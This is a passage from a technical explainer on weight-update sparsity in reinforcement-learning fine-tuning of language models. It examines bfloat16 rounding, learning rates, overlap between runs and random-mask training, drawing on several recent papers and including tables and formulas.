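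The broad pattern appears early. Zhu and colleagues recorded the share of changed weights in each row and column of some attention matrices at steps 240, 720 and 1,200. The overall share rose, but along the dimension where the changes form bands, the same rows or columns continued to have the highest shares. Because this evidence is about rows and columns, it doesn't show how early one could identify the individual weights.

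Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model already finds likely. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers generated by the model itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one case and 69.4% in another. DPO without prior supervised training on the same kind of data left only about 7%. Two safeguards that keep a model close to its starting behaviour made little difference. For instance, a GRPO run with a penalty for drifting away left 69.8% of the weights unchanged, compared with 68.8% without the penalty. (GRPO samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average.)

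Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which is usually smaller in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Several of these comparisons rely on published models whose training settings also differed. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared. Familiar text may still contribute, for example by making successive updates cancel out. But small gradients alone would not be enough to explain the sparsity, because Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size.

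### What a stored number can register

The learning rate has this effect because of bfloat16 rounding. The exact gap between neighbouring values is

gap near w = 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7)

A weight's stored value changes only if the weight's total movement exceeds half the gap between adjacent representable values. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so the movement must exceed 0.00006. A movement of 0.00002 leaves a weight of 0.02 unchanged but shifts a weight of 0.001 by about three representable values. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight near 0.02 needs about 60 training steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

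In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with GRPO and found that about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step. Yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next, close to the 95% to 98% predicted from the sizes of the weights alone. These results contradict Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that most weights remain "untouched" throughout training.

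Changing the number format changes the result:

- *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) compares bfloat16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, whose values are eight times closer together at typical weight sizes. After the first four optimizer steps on a 1.5-billion-weight model, 1.16% of the weights had changed in bfloat16 and 9.21% in FP16.
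- Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in 32-bit numbers. Performance was identical, and the updates were no longer sparse.

Many programs keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where updates too small to change a bfloat16 weight on their own add up until its value changes. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) describes another common setup that keeps no such copy, so each update below the threshold is lost. In that setup, rounding can affect what the model learns as well as what the comparison detects.

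Zhu and colleagues object that rounding cannot be the whole cause, because their software keeps the 32-bit copy. A steady push on any weight would eventually show, so the weights that never change must be ones that training pushes only weakly. This holds if the run is long enough, but *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) estimates that a steadily drifting weight takes 50 to 200 steps to cross a rounding boundary, and may never cross if the learning rate decays. Most of Zhu and colleagues' runs lasted 150 to 320 steps. In runs of that length, a moderate push on a large weight can look the same as no push at all.

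The rule for counting a change matters too, as the results for tighter tolerances in Mukherjee and colleagues' appendix show:

| Model and algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

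The 96.0% at the top of their range thus falls to 71.8% when almost any stored difference counts as a change. Zhu and colleagues, with their stricter test, found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore still leaves more weights unchanged, though the exact percentages depend on the test. At the other extreme, *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by at least 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights. By this rule, fine-tuning all the weights of a 14-billion-weight model changed none of them.

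### Whether starting size explains the overlap

Small weights can change by smaller amounts without the change being lost to rounding, and the same weights start small in every run, so rounding alone could make two runs agree on which weights changed. Suppose that every weight drifts by a random amount, independently in each run, and that no weight is more useful than any other. A weight counts as changed if its drift exceeds its rounding threshold, which is proportional to its starting size and therefore the same in both runs.

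If the thresholds and drifts have the same distribution, a weight's threshold and its drifts in the two runs are three random draws from that distribution. The weight changes in a given run half the time, and it changes in both runs when the threshold is the smallest of the three, which happens a third of the time. So 67% of the weights that change in one run also change in the other, compared with the 50% overlap expected by chance.

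For other cases one must assume a shape. If both weights and drifts follow a bell curve, and r is the typical threshold divided by the typical drift, then

share changed in one run = 1 − (2/π) · arctan(r)

share changed in both = 1 − (4/π) · arctan(r) + (2/π) · arcsin(r² / (1 + r²))

With r = 1.54, 36.7% of the weights change in each run and 23.0% change in both, an overlap of 63%. The table shows the same calculation for the published comparisons. Where the two runs changed different shares of the weights, the calculation uses a different typical drift for each run, and the table gives the overlap as a share of the smaller set.

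| Comparison | Chance | Starting size alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, new seed | 36.7% | 63% | 60.5% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, new data | 36.7% | 83% | 67.1% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, new seed, data and algorithm | 23.0% | 75% | 59.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues, five runs, one matrix type (Jaccard similarity) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

This is inferred from simple assumptions, not measured. Real weights do not follow an exact bell curve, and Mukherjee and colleagues' tolerance, which ignores small changes to the smallest weights, would lower the calculated figures in the first three rows, especially where few weights changed. Still, the calculation shows that two runs can overlap about as much as observed when they share only their starting weights.

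Published tests support the mechanism but do not settle how much it explains. Reinforcement learning tends to change small weights rather than principal ones, and Zhu and colleagues found that most of the principal weights it did change were also small. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) estimates that rounding would freeze 24% to 48% of the weights in each attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen3-1.7B. These would be mostly the large weights, since they would account for 76% to 93% of the sum of the matrix's squared weights.

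In the most direct experiment, Zhu and colleagues altered the starting weights in two layers of a 4-billion-weight model without changing the model's outputs. They rotated the coordinates that certain attention matrices use internally in both layers, and also reordered the attention heads in one. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning and compared the weights that training changed with those changed in an ordinary run. The two sets overlapped only at chance level in the altered layers, but still overlapped strongly in the others.

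They interpret this as causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the updates, but the overlap would also vanish under the rounding explanation. A rotation mixes the entries of a matrix, so a position that held a small weight may now hold a large one, and reordering heads moves small weights to new positions. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing whether two runs still change the same weights when only weights of similar starting size are compared. Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report that comparison.

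Starting size may not fully explain which weights change. The changed weights form bands, which also appear in Llama and Mistral models. These bands could come from rows of unusually small weights, from neurons that receive consistently stronger gradients, or from both.

### Random sets that train equally well

Some weights change repeatedly in fine-tuning, but training may not need those particular weights. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov used GRPO to train a random 1% of the weights in every matrix and froze the rest. They tested 20 of these random selections, called masks, on small Qwen2.5 models of about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, training for 100 to 150 steps on mathematics problems and a name-sorting task. Nearly all the masks did at least as well as training every weight.

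The random masks all worked, although they had few weights in common. Their Jaccard similarity was about 0.005, as expected for random masks of this size. Training randomly chosen weights also did better than training only the first or the last layer.

They then varied the number of trained weights, using five masks at each level:

| Share of weights trained | Number in the 0.5-billion model | Learning rate | Outcome |
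|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 490 million | 0.000001 | baseline |
| 1% | 4.9 million | 0.0001 | matches the baseline |
| 0.1% | 490,000 | 0.001 | roughly matches |
| 0.05% | 247,000 | 0.001 | roughly matches |
| 0.01% | 49,000 | 0.001 | sharp decline |
| 0.001% | about 4,000 | 0.005 | collapse |

If many weights contribute to the same change in the output, a hundredth as many weights must each move about a hundred times as far. The learning rates for 1% and 0.1% follow this rule exactly. For 0.01%, the rule gives a learning rate of 0.01, ten times the rate that worked best, so the decline may begin where the necessary steps become too large for stable training. Larger steps are also less likely to be lost to rounding. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a single step is enough to change the stored value of most weights below about 0.03.

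The paper's explanation rests on how little the model's behaviour changes in each step. For a small update Δ, the divergence between the old and new output probabilities is about ½ · Δᵀ F Δ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, a table of how sensitive those probabilities are to each pair of weights. The argument has three assumptions:

1. Only a few directions in F, say r of them, have a noticeable effect on the outputs.
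2. Each of those directions is spread over very many weights, with none dominating.
3. Each update is small enough for the approximation to hold.

Movement outside the r directions then hardly matters. Changing only a random set of weights can reproduce almost any useful movement within those directions if the set has sufficiently more than r weights, because each direction involves changing some of the weights in the set.

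The two-weight network from the beginning is the smallest example. Its output depends only on w₁ + w₂, so only one direction in weight space affects the output, and both weights contribute equally to it. Either weight alone can produce any change in the sum, but it must move twice as far as each weight would if both moved equally.

Adewuyi and colleagues estimated r at about 44 from the gradients of the 0.5-billion model on the sorting task. This estimate is consistent with the success of random masks but doesn't explain where they fail, because performance was already falling sharply with 49,000 trained weights, about a thousand times r. The assumption that no weight dominates is also false for some language models, which have super weights. In one such model, training only a set of very large weights reduced performance to chance. A random 1% of the weights will usually include none of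 the few super weights, which may be part of why training a random sample is safe. Even so, training collapsed more often with random masks than with all the weights, and the models were small and the runs short.

There is also evidence from LoRA adapters that position can matter. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) uses GRPO to train a limited number of weights inside LoRA's added matrices, and reports that random placement fails while placement guided by gradients works. LoRA's added matrix is a product BA, where A starts with random values. When A was randomly changed by a tenth of its size, 92% to 94% of the 10,000 highest-ranked positions in B stayed the same. When the change was as large as A itself, 42% to 54% did. The ranking therefore depends partly on the pretrained model and partly on A's random start. Adapter weights are not learned in pretraining, so this result limits how far the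 random-mask finding extends but does not contradict it.

### A set that recurs need not be required

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning keeps changing many of the same weights, and Adewuyi and colleagues found that training almost any 1% of the weights is enough. Both can be true, because a weight can change in every run without being necessary for training. When we fine-tuned the two-weight network from 9 and 1 towards a target of 10.04, only w₂ changed, because rounding erased the update to w₁. Every seed would give the same updated set. But if w₂ is frozen, w₁ must move by 0.04, which is large enough to survive rounding, and w₁ becomes 9.0625. The output is then 10.06 instead of 10.02, which is nearly as close to the target.

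Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing this in a real model. They chose masks from the pretrained weights alone and trained a 1.5-billion-weight model under each for 320 and 500 steps. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score at step 320 | Score at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
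| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the weights that reinforcement learning tends to change scored 0.9 to 1.5 points higher than training a random set of the same size. Training only the principal weights, which reinforcement learning tends to avoid, still came within four points of full training. The paper's settings suggest that all the masks used the same learning rate, which would have put the principal weights at a disadvantage. These weights tend to be large, so rounding hides more of their movement, and *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* needed much larger steps to make its small random sets work.

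Selecting weights by size and geometry therefore has some value, at least at a fixed learning rate, and it requires only the pretrained model, with no further training. A stricter test would freeze the weights that changed in several ordinary runs, train the others, and tune the learning rate separately for each set. If that model did as well, the recurring weights would merely be the easiest ones to change.
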